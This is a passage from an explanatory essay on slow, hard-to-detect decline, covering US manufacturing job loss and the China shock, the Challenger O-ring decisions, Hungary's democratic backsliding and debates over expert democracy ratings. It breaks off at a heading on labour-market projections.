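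Erosion from ploughing has probably slowed too, though the evidence is weaker. UMass Amherst's *Saving Our Soil* reports a modelled loss of 1.1 kg of soil per square metre a year, mostly from ploughing. That is about 1 mm of depth, compared with a historical average of 1.8 mm from all causes. About 40 percent of Midwestern cropland is now unploughed, and the model suggests that leaving all of it unploughed would prevent about 95 percent of the next century's loss. But the model also predicts that erosion will slow even if farming doesn't change, because ploughing flattens the hills and leaves less topsoil on them to lose.

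## Deindustrialization: national totals that hid the decline

According to official figures, American factories kept producing more while employing an ever smaller share of the country's workers. Most of the growth in output came from one small industry, computers and electronics, but many economists took the rising total as a sign that manufacturing was healthy. National averages also gave little indication of how badly some places were doing.

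### Factory jobs since the 1950s

In 1953, 35 percent of American private-sector employees worked in manufacturing. By 2016 just under 10 percent did, according to *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018). The share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That is an average relative decline of 2 percent a year, the same rate at which the imaginary town in the first section lost jobs.

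The number of factory jobs rose to a peak of more than 19 million in 1979, then fell by 1.4 million in the 1980s, mostly in metals, textiles and clothing. It was nearly stable in the 1990s. The official count fell by 700,000 between 1989 and 2000, but factories also took on about a million more temporary workers, who are counted under services because agencies employ them. Manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, a fifth of the total, and another 1.5 million by 2016.

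A steady fall in manufacturing's share of employment can become a steep fall in the number of factory jobs. In the 1970s manufacturing had about a quarter of all jobs, so losing 0.4 percentage points a year cut its share by about 1.6 percent. The number of factory jobs could still rise because total payroll employment was growing by 2.5 percent a year, according to figures in *Changes in U.S. Industrial Structure* (Lawrence 1983). By 2000 the share was about 13 percent, so the same loss cut it by 3 percent a year, and total employment was growing too slowly to offset this. Overall growth thus kept the decline out of the job numbers for decades, though this arithmetic doesn't explain why the share fell.

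In Britain, factory employment peaked in the mid-1960s and fell steeply in the early 1980s. Both countries later lost especially many factory jobs to Chinese competition because their imports from China rose sharply and their exports to China did not, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). Germany sold much more to China and lost fewer jobs.

### How computers carried the total

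Real output is output adjusted for inflation. From 1979 to 2000 the real output of American manufacturing grew almost as fast as that of the whole private sector. If an industry's output keeps pace while its employment falls behind, its output per worker must be growing faster than elsewhere:

gap in job growth = shortfall in output growth + excess in productivity growth

From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment. In the official figures, slower output growth accounts for 15 percent of that gap and faster productivity growth for 85 percent. Many economists and journalists took productivity growth to mean automation. They concluded that machines had replaced factory workers, as tractors had replaced farm workers, and that the industry itself was strong.

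Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, repeated the calculation excluding the computer and electronics industry. The table gives manufacturing's real output growth as a percentage of the private sector's.

| Period | All manufacturing | Without computers and electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99 | 94 |
| 1979–2000 | 97 | 45 |
| 2000–2016 | 63 | 12 |

Without computers, slower output growth accounts for 61 percent of the gap in job growth, and faster productivity growth for only 39 percent.

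The computer industry seemed to grow so fast because of how statisticians adjust for quality. To calculate real output, they divide the value of what an industry produces by a price index. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's faster computer than for last year's, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. *Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) reports that the official price index for microprocessors fell by 52 percent a year from 1997 to 2011. At that rate, a chip maker with constant dollar sales would more than double its real output every year.

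A total grows at roughly the average rate of its parts, weighted by their size. Between 1997 and 2007, computers and electronics made up 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing's value added, and their real output grew by 22 percent a year. The rest of manufacturing grew by 1.2 percent. With a weight of 11.5 percent for computers,

0.115 × 22 + 0.885 × 1.2 = 2.5 + 1.1 = 3.6 percent a year

This matches the official growth rate for all manufacturing, which was higher than the economy's 2.9 percent. About a ninth of the sector accounted for more than two-thirds of its growth. The industry stayed small in dollars because its prices fell about as fast as its measured quantity rose.

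The effect was even larger in some states. Oregon's manufacturing sector grew 15.1 percent a year over the same decade, the fastest in the country. Without computers and electronics, it grew 1.1 percent a year and ranked 25th.

Houseman thinks statisticians are right to adjust for quality, because a faster computer is worth more to its user. But the adjusted figure can't show how many machines American factories made or how many workers they needed. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the motor industry's real output rose by about 3.5 percent a year. Better cars account for some of that difference, and moving parts production and assembly abroad probably accounts for more of it.

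Productivity can also rise without any automation. Suppose one furniture factory makes 100 tables with 10 workers and another makes 100 with 40. Together they make four tables per worker. If imports close the second factory, the average rises to ten. Houseman describes a similar case in the furniture industry, where imports closed most of the large plants making wooden bedroom and dining furniture. A researcher investigated two large surviving plants and found that one made furniture that customers assembled themselves, and the other imported all its wooden furniture from China.

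Removing the fastest-growing part of any total makes growth look slower, so Houseman has to justify leaving out computers in particular. She argues that the industry's growth came mostly from better product design, while production of the machines was moving to Asia. That is a good reason not to use the total to judge how factories were doing. It doesn't establish what caused the job losses, and she warns against using this kind of arithmetic to do so.

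### Productivity and demand

Robert Lawrence, an economist at Harvard, still attributes most of the long decline to productivity. In *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth* (2017), he argues that rising productivity made goods cheaper, but people did not buy enough extra goods to keep factory employment up. Over 69 years, the price of goods relative to services and buildings fell by about three-quarters while the relative quantity Americans bought nearly doubled, so relative spending on goods fell by about half.

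He also points out that manufacturing's share of employment fell in every rich country he examined, including Germany, Japan and Italy, which exported more manufactured goods than they imported. Between 1973 and 2010 the average fall was 0.39 percentage points a year, almost the same as in the United States. After 2010, American manufacturing productivity stopped growing and the share nearly stopped falling, even though the trade deficit in manufactured goods widened, as one would expect if productivity mattered more than trade.

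Lawrence's paper came out a month before the first version of Houseman's, but much of it holds despite her criticism. The share began falling in the 1950s, before imports were large, and his figures on spending don't depend on how much American factories produced.

His explanation is weaker for the years after 2000. Spending figures include imports, and cheap imports lower the price of goods just as productivity growth does. Houseman finds that, excluding computers, American manufacturers' prices rose nearly as fast as prices across the private sector, so productivity did little to lower the relative prices of most American manufactured goods. She also reports that after 2000 Americans' real consumption of manufactured goods grew faster than their consumption of services. Weak demand for goods therefore can't explain why American factories outside the computer industry increased their output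 by only about 0.2 percent a year over the same period.

Lawrence also notes that a straight line fitted to manufacturing's share of employment from 1960 to 1980 predicts the share in 2010 almost exactly. He infers that the same forces were at work throughout. They may have been, but the share could have followed the same line if one cause had faded while another took over.

### Losses that national averages spread out

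In a country of ten towns with 1,000 jobs each, nine towns could gain 20 jobs each while the tenth loses 150. National employment would rise by 0.3 percent, even though one town had lost 15 percent of its jobs. The national figure would still be a fair summary if the tenth town's workers moved quickly to the other nine, as economists mostly assumed they would.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested what happened by dividing the United States into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Some zones made toys, furniture or shoes, in which Chinese exports were growing rapidly, and others made goods that China hardly sold. The team allocated the growth in Chinese imports to each zone according to its industries at the start. In the slightly different version that the researchers used later,

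exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports ÷ size of the US market)

If new Chinese imports equal 10 percent of the American furniture market, a zone with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 2 percentage points from that industry, while a zone with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.2 points.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which wouldn't hurt domestic producers in the same way. To isolate the effect of China's growing ability to export, the team predicted American imports from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They compared a zone more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one less exposed than three-quarters. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed zone lost an extra 4.5 percent of its manufacturing jobs. The share of its population in work fell by an extra 0.8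 percentage points, and pay fell relative to the other zone.

Some of the damage would not have appeared in the unemployment rate, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. More people in the exposed zones left the labour force, and more claimed disability benefits. In the early 2000s, a housing boom also hid some of the effect on less-educated workers, according to research that Houseman cites.

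Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. Lawrence argues that trade was a minor cause, citing a later estimate by the same three economists and two colleagues that Chinese imports eliminated 985,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than a fifth of the total loss. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether a fifth or a quarter is a large share.

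Other critics think the effect was smaller still. *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collects studies that used different methods or data and found effects less than half as large. It also disputes the national estimate, because comparing zones can show that one did worse than another but not how either would have done without Chinese imports. A difference of two percentage points could mean that one zone lost 3 percent of its jobs and the other lost 1 percent, or that one lost 1 percent and the other gained 1 percent. If cheap Chinese parts helped factories everywhere, the comparison would miss it.

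This is a serious objection to the national total but a much weaker one to the local findings. In AEI's illustration, two areas each start with 20,000 manufacturing workers among 200,000 people of working age. On the 2013 estimates, the heavily exposed area would end up with about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the lightly exposed one. AEI considers this difference too small to explain a political backlash because it is only 1.4 percent of working-age people, but it is also about one in seven of the factory workers each area started with.

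### Whether places or people recovered

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that manufacturing employment, employment rates and incomes in exposed zones were still lower in 2019.

The three economists and two colleagues used government records that follow individual workers from job to job in their 2025 study, so they could distinguish a zone's recovery from that of its individual workers. The table shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average changed after 2000, relative to an average zone. Job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the employment rate is in percentage points.

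| Outcome | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained jobs overall, but a smaller share of their people were in work because their populations had grown faster than their jobs did. For example, a town that goes from 70 jobs for 100 people to 72 jobs for 105 has more jobs but a lower employment rate. The shortfall remaining in 2019 could be due to chance, while the fall by 2010 is clearer.

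The new jobs went mostly to other people. Many were in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and the people who took them were more often women, graduates, immigrants or young Hispanic Americans. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move to another zone for a job, although economists had expected the opposite. Their employment rate had mostly caught up by 2019, but more of them worked in industries that pay less. The number of local jobs fully recovered, so anyone who tracked only that total would have missed these changes.

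Autor and colleagues also found that most of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people, especially white men without degrees, entering the sector. Layoff counts don't include young men who never get a factory job, and the same problem arises with young workers and AI. But closures were common too, which made part of the decline visible. The number of American manufacturing establishments fell by 22 percent between 2000 and 2014.

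### Who saw it at the time

Many people noticed that manufacturing was declining, and by the mid-1970s British economists were debating the causes of deindustrialization. Robert Bacon and Walter Eltis blamed a growing public sector for drawing resources away from industry, while Ajit Singh, at Cambridge, asked whether British industry could still export enough to pay for the country's imports.

In 1982, Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison argued in *The Deindustrialization of America* that companies were withdrawing investment from American plants and abandoning the communities that depended on them. They focused on closures and towns, so they saw losses that gains elsewhere can cancel out in a national total. A year later, Lawrence called the country's loss of competitiveness a "national obsession" and described fears that America would become "a nation of hamburger stands".

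Lawrence thought the fears were mistaken, and titled part of his paper "The myth of U.S. deindustrialization". By his figures, manufacturing employment had risen from 15.2 million in 1950 to 20.3 million in 1980. Goods made up 45.6 percent of real national output in 1960 and 45.3 percent in 1980. He blamed the slump of the early 1980s mainly on recession and a strong dollar. He also argued that a fall in industry's share of employment did little harm if the number of jobs held up, because that share could fall just from industry hiring fewer new workers.

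He had a reasonable case. In the 1970s computers had not yet distorted the output figures much, and manufacturing employment stayed fairly steady for most of the next two decades, collapsing only around 2000. But employment never returned to its 1979 peak, and people kept the same confidence in output figures even when the figures had become a much worse guide.

The journalist William Greider warned in a 1997 book that moving factories to low-wage countries was eliminating good middle-class jobs. The Forward's *What Globalization Has Wrought* recalls that the economist Paul Krugman dismissed the book and said Greider should have consulted "competent economists". The article concludes that Greider was right. He was right about many factory towns, but he had predicted a much broader decline, in Americans' general standard of living.

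In a 2018 essay about what he and others had missed, Krugman suggests that the estimates of around 1995 were probably right to find that trade had only modest effects (quoted at length by himaginary, 2018, in *グローバリゼーション*, a Japanese economics blog). Those estimates relied on data from the early 1990s, and trade then grew far more than anyone expected. Low-income countries supplied 9 percent of American manufacturing imports in 1991, 15 percent in 2000 and 28 percent in 2007, according to Autor and colleagues. People kept citing the earlier estimates even after conditions had changed.

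The University of Melbourne's *Paul Krugman* reports that he also told an audience that economists had underestimated how much the pace of change matters. The years after 2000 are an odd example of creeping normality because the loss was fast. Manufacturing employment fell by about 3 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, and some towns lost a large employer in a day. The earlier, slower decline helped people dismiss the fast one as more of the same.

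Not every economist accepts that the profession missed much. In Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, Brad DeLong replied to Krugman that the surge in trade was one of the weaker forces behind rising inequality. That may be true for the country as a whole but overlook what happened in particular places.

Hanson (2026) writes in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* that economists overlooked how heavily some towns depended on a few exposed industries, how lasting the harm from losing a factory job could be, and how rarely people move away. Evidence on the last two points already existed. A well-known 1993 study of laid-off workers in Pennsylvania had found long-term earnings losses of about 25 percent, and a 2000 study had found that less-educated workers seldom left declining areas. Few people connected these findings to the rise in Chinese exports.

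The weakness of output outside the computer industry was easier to miss. Anyone could have calculated it from published figures, but someone looking only at the headline total would have seen no reason to. *Cautionary Details on U.S. Manufacturing Productivity*, a 2012 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, discussed Houseman's early work on the subject. It described the familiar story of healthy output and rising productivity, which the blog's author admitted to having told "a time or two myself".

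The national decline in factory work was seen but discounted, and economists largely failed to detect how severe and lasting the local damage was until about 2013. Residents of the affected towns knew that the factory had closed, but they could not easily tell whether their town was an exception, and the national figures made it look like one.

Detecting the damage would have helped only if a policy reached the people affected. The United States already had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance. But in the zones hit by Chinese competition, disability payments per person rose more than thirty times as much as payments from that programme. Hanson now favours subsidies for training and investment in distressed places. He warns that markets adjust slowly even when they succeed, as in Pittsburgh, which took more than a generation to replace steel with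 health care and robotics.

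## Institutional decay: steps that each looked acceptable

Institutions usually have someone who decides whether the next step is acceptable. Engineers approve a part before it flies, and courts check a new law against the constitution. But it is rarely anyone's job to compare the combined effect of the steps with the starting point. An institution can therefore drift far from its original standards even if every step passes review.

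Suppose an inspector accepts wear up to 10 percent worse than the worst accepted so far. After eight decisions that each accept the full 10 percent, the accepted wear has more than doubled, although the inspector has applied the same rule every time. A fixed limit of 50 percent above the original level would have stopped this at the fifth decision.

Checking each step against the rules has a different weakness, because the risk of relaxing one safeguard depends on which others are in place. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, both fail only once in 10,000. Different officials can each justify relaxing one safeguard by pointing to the other, so both decisions look safe unless someone considers them together.

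### The O-rings on Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup behind it. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch either ring.

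*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the shuttle flew. The damage they had accepted became the standard for the next review. The flight record in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows the main steps.

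| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First damage to a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Damage to two primary rings | Accepted it, having calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches; a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot beyond primary rings, and the first signs of heat on a secondary ring | Called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
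| April 1985 | A primary ring that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and damage to its secondary ring | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| October 1985 | More damage, including soot beyond primary rings in two joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

The safety margin in 1984 was about 5 percent, and the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the primary O-ring would seal. NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test too weak to reveal the bad seal, and raised the test pressure. They knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the O-rings, which let hot gas through. As they raised the pressure in two stages, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

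Each safe return seemed to support the decision to fly again. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. A booster that fails on average once in 25 flights still has a 38 percent chance of surviving the first 24, so the safe flights before the Challenger accident had not shown that the risk was small.

The two rings also show how people can use each of two safeguards to justify accepting a weakness in the other. By the end of 1982 NASA had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint flexed, and in 1983 it waived its own requirement for a backup. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in the waiver, told the Commission that he had expected the primary ring always to work and a backup to be available most of the time. In 1985 the top-level review accepted damage to primary rings partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring.

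### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference because the forecast was for 22°F (−5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Even this warning took its standard from a flight, in January 1985, that had let soot past the primary rings. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion, and the shuttle launched with its joints at about 31°F.

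The Challenger engineers had more data than they used when they tried to persuade NASA, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says they did not have enough. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, an O-ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, it still had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

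The flight record also contained a pattern that nobody had worked out. That night managers looked only at flights with damage, which had happened in both cool and warm weather. When undamaged flights are included, the record shows that the type of joint that failed had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters were recovered. One other warm flight had lost its boosters at sea. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

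The higher leak-test pressure doesn't explain this pattern. Of the 15 flights after NASA raised the pressure for these joints, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. But rings in the nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too, which may be why temperature did not stand out to people looking at the whole record.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

In Psych Safety's summary, Vaughan's book concludes that no rules were broken and that the disaster happened because people conformed to their organisation's norms. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives. *System Effects*, her later account, adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so worn O-rings looked like a clear signal only in hindsight.

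The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre that managed the boosters, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. Its report also contradicts the claim that nobody broke the rules, because NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up and they did not report this one. Five days before the launch, someone marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. Thiokol had requested the closure, and when the Commission asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell said he had been asked to do it.

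The people who made the decisions came to accept more damage to the joint, but some engineers who understood it never did. Leon Ray of NASA called the unchanged joint design unacceptable in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and by December his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joints.

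The damage also did not grow steadily. The deepest erosion that engineers ever found on a primary ring in the type of joint that failed occurred on the shuttle's second flight. Damage later became more frequent and took new forms, such as soot beyond the primary ring, so the record does not neatly fit an account in which the accepted limit rose gradually.

People did consider the damage as a whole on one occasion, 19 August 1985, when NASA headquarters received a briefing that listed every earlier case and concluded that flying was still safe. The Commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Vaughan's account is convincing for the years up to 1984, when reviewers compared each case with the last. By the second half of 1985, managers had the whole record, and the main failure was that they kept flying while they looked for a repair.

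The investigation into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found the same pattern with foam that broke off the fuel tank. Two disasters make the idea more credible, but NASA also accepted many faults that never hurt anyone, so accepting a fault as normal doesn't by itself show that a disaster is coming.

### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in Hungary. The existing electoral system gave it more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. Some of the responses below come from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and the OSCE, an intergovernmental body that monitors elections and media freedom.

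| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court and stopped the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws | The Venice Commission criticised the limits on the court |
| December 2010 | A media law created a regulator made up entirely of Fidesz nominees | The OSCE's media representative objected; the European Commission was satisfied after limited amendments |
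| April 2011 | The governing parties passed a new constitution alone | The Venice Commission welcomed its democratic principles but criticised the haste |
| 2011–2012 | The retirement age for judges fell from 70 to 62 | The EU's top court ruled that this was age discrimination |
| December 2011 | A new election law cut the number of seats, redrew districts and abolished the second round | After the 2014 election, OSCE observers said Fidesz had enjoyed an undue advantage |
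| March 2013 | A constitutional amendment annulled the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings | The Venice Commission saw a threat to constitutional justice |
| 2017 | New laws targeted the Central European University and foreign-funded charities | The EU's top court ruled against both laws in 2020 |
| Late 2018 | Friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review | Press freedom groups protested |

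The case about judges shows how narrowly a court can review a single step. The new retirement age removed about a tenth of Hungary's judges, many of them in senior posts, and let the government's allies appoint many replacements. The court ruled on age discrimination because the EU had a rule against it. Hungary then changed the law, but many judges did not return to their old positions.

The government often defended a disputed rule by naming another European country that had it. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate", assembled from rules that were each unremarkable in the countries they came from. The rules also affected one another. For example, a restriction on the media matters more when the court that might strike it down has lost some of its powers.

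Fidesz had not campaigned in 2010 on replacing the constitution, so voters had no chance to judge the whole programme in advance. But observers soon saw the direction. In July 2013 the European Parliament criticised the overall trend of repeated constitutional changes as well as the individual laws. In 2018 it voted to begin the procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights. By then the obstacle was mainly the difficulty of acting, because suspension required every other government to agree and Poland's promised to block it.

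The best-known measure of the decline comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that combines experts' ratings of countries on specific questions. Hvylya's *Cato Study Maps How Hungary Dropped to Last Place* reports that Hungary's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 in 2010 to 0.32 in 2024. The average fall was about 0.024 points, or 5 percent, a year. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, changed Hungary from "Free" to "Partly Free" in 2019. V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy in its 2020 report. In 2022 the European Parliament repeated the label "hybrid regime", according to the Media Pluralism Monitor's *Hungary 2026* (2026).

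Such labels change late because they depend on a threshold. If a country's score falls evenly from 0.65 to 0.32 and the threshold is halfway, the label changes in year seven, after half the loss has happened. The label can also make a gradual loss look sudden, as the record of whether a lake froze can.

Hungarians voted Orbán out on 12 April 2026, after his sixteen years in power (Democracy Vista, *Hungary starts the long walk back to the free world*, 2026). The result showed that the opposition could still win, but not that earlier elections had been fair. In 2014, for instance, Fidesz kept two-thirds of the seats with only 45 percent of the vote.

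### Why voters may reward a partial step

Some leaders gain support when they attack democratic norms, even though surveys suggest that most voters dislike such attacks. Grillo and Prato (2021) offer an explanation in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*. In their model, a leader first decides whether to challenge a norm, for example by threatening a court, and then decides how far to go. Between the two decisions, voters form an expectation of the outcome. They later judge the leader partly by the outcome itself and partly by whether it was better or worse than they expected.

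A leader who makes a challenge and then partly retreats can therefore benefit from relief. From the model's equations, a voter who opposes backsliding will think better of this leader than of one who never made the challenge if

*η* × (expected severity − actual severity) > actual severity

Here *η* is the weight that voters give to relief or disappointment. Suppose *η* is 1, full escalation has a severity of 1, and a partial retreat has a severity of 0.2. If voters think the two are equally likely, they expect a severity of 0.6. A partial retreat then causes harm of 0.2 but brings relief of 0.4, so the leader gains support even though the norm has weakened. Full escalation would cause harm of 1 and disappointment of 0.4.

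Unlike a shifting baseline, this standard depends on what voters fear will happen next rather than what they remember, so they could know exactly how things stood in 2010 and still feel relieved. The model also predicts that challenges are more common when voters are unsure what a leader really wants, and that polarisation can make challenges rarer but more severe.

Grillo and Prato illustrate the idea with Matteo Salvini, whose approval rating rose by 9 percentage points during a clash with Italy's president in 2018. But they compare polls from mid-May and late June, and Salvini became interior minister on 1 June, so some of the rise may have been the popularity that new ministers often enjoy.

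The model only partly fits Hungary. Changing the media law after complaints from Brussels looks like a partial retreat, but Fidesz carried out most of its plans in full, which according to the model should have reduced its support. The model also covers only one challenge. A leader who repeated the tactic would do more damage each time, but voters might learn to expect the retreat and feel less relief.

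Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment that compares gradual with abrupt erosion of the same total size. Existing experiments mostly test whether people would still vote for a candidate who had violated a particular norm. A direct test could show one group Hungary's rules in 2009 and 2018 side by side, and show another group the same changes one law at a time, with a vote after each. If the second group were more willing to re-elect the government, that would be evidence that small steps make erosion easier to accept.

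### Declining democracy or stricter experts

According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, the level of democracy for the average person in the world is back to where it was in 1978. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 and, for the first time in more than 50 years, does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. The figure for the average person gives populous countries more weight. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the recent decline is much smaller when every country counts equally.

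The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether some of the measured decline came from the experts' judgment. They collected indicators that need less judgment, such as election results, and found little sign of global decline. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, but killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

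If all experts become stricter at the same time,

change in average score = real change + change due to strictness

and the scores alone cannot separate the two. News coverage of democratic decline might make experts notice more faults, so that, as *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* describes the concern, a high score would be harder to earn in 2020 than in 2000. People in the laboratory similarly called more dots blue when blue dots became rare. Creeping normality would have the opposite effect. Experts who got used to damaged institutions would become more lenient, and their scores would understate the decline.

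Little and Meng accepted that Hungary's decline was real. In a later reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they said they had wanted to provoke debate, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

V-Dem researchers answered with several tests. Knutsen and colleagues argue that general pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Ratings for free expression and civil society fell most often, and ratings for the conduct of elections fell least often. Experts who had become stricter might also lower their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any since 2019, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism.

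These tests make a large, uniform bias unlikely. They are less likely to detect a bias that mainly affects countries in the news, or one that affects questions about the press more than questions about vote counting. Experts may also leave old ratings unchanged because revising them takes time.

For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues then ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts. Of these, 88 percent believed that global democracy had declined over the past decade. Half rated the global trend before the trend in the country they knew best, and half did so in the opposite order. Those who considered the world first rated their own country's trend 0.04 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02).

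As a comparison, the researchers asked about the quality of local restaurants. Thinking about global democracy lowered that rating by a statistically significant 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood. But the interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the experiment doesn't show that experts resist pessimism better on democracy than on restaurants. Changing the order of questions is also a much weaker influence than ten years of gloomy news.

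In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for the suspected bias in 19 rounds of surveys about democracy in the United States. They did not find it, though they could not test the hypothesis directly.

Many of Little and Meng's indicators only distinguish very undemocratic countries from all the others, so a democracy can deteriorate a great deal before its rating changes. More than 40% of the yearly country records in their index are missing at least a quarter of the data. Little and Meng reply that if leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning more elections. This is a fair challenge to claims of a large global decline, but it is less useful for a single country, because an unpopular government can lose even an election skewed in its favor, as Fidesz did in 2026.

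The size of the global decline is therefore uncertain, but the decline in countries such as Hungary is well established. Knutsen and colleagues also find that a global trend is hard to see in changes over one year, but that over ten years clearly more countries decline than improve.

A record of events, such as the list of Hungarian laws above, avoids much of the dispute over experts' standards because a law's date and text don't change, but someone still has to judge the laws' combined effect. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) also warns that such records are hard to combine into a score for comparing countries.

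### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary case that many experts rate on the same scale as real ones. For example, a vignette might describe a country where ministers often telephone editors to complain, but most newspapers print the story anyway. Expert A gives its press freedom 3 out of 4, and expert B gives it 2. Both then give a real country 2. Expert A has rated the real country's press as less free than the imaginary one's, and expert B has rated them equal, so the experts disagree even though their scores for the real country match. A statistical model can use the vignette ratings to estimate how strict each expert is and adjust the scores.

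V-Dem combines this with bridge coding, in which an expert on one country also rates another. The two methods make it easier to compare a strict expert's ratings of Hungary with a lenient expert's ratings of Kenya. V-Dem's *Methodology v16* reports that about 600 experts, or 12 percent, have done bridge coding, and that V-Dem aims for at least five experts on every question for each country.

Comparing 2010 with 2025 is harder. An expert who rates a vignette only once shows how strict they were at that time, and the adjustment works across years only if their standard stays the same. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter for the same years. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

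Repeating the vignettes would test for drift more directly. If the same experts rated the imaginary newspapers 3 in 2015 and 2 in 2025, their standard would have tightened, because the description had not changed. If they gave 3 both times while their rating of a real country fell, the fall would be more credible. The method still assumes that experts read the description the same way each time and judge an imaginary country as strictly as a real one, which may not be true of an expert who has watched friends lose their jobs at a newspaper.

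## Forecasts of slow change and how they went wrong

A written forecast can serve as a fixed baseline because it records what people expected before a change happened. A growing gap between forecast and outcome may then reveal a slow change that looks small from year to year. But forecasts can also hide change if forecasters keep expecting an unusual trend to fade and other people plan as if it will.

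The US Bureau of Labor Statistics provides an unusually good record for checking forecasts of slow change. Every two years it publishes ten-year projections of the American labour market, and it later compares them with what happened.

### Ten-year projections of factory jobs

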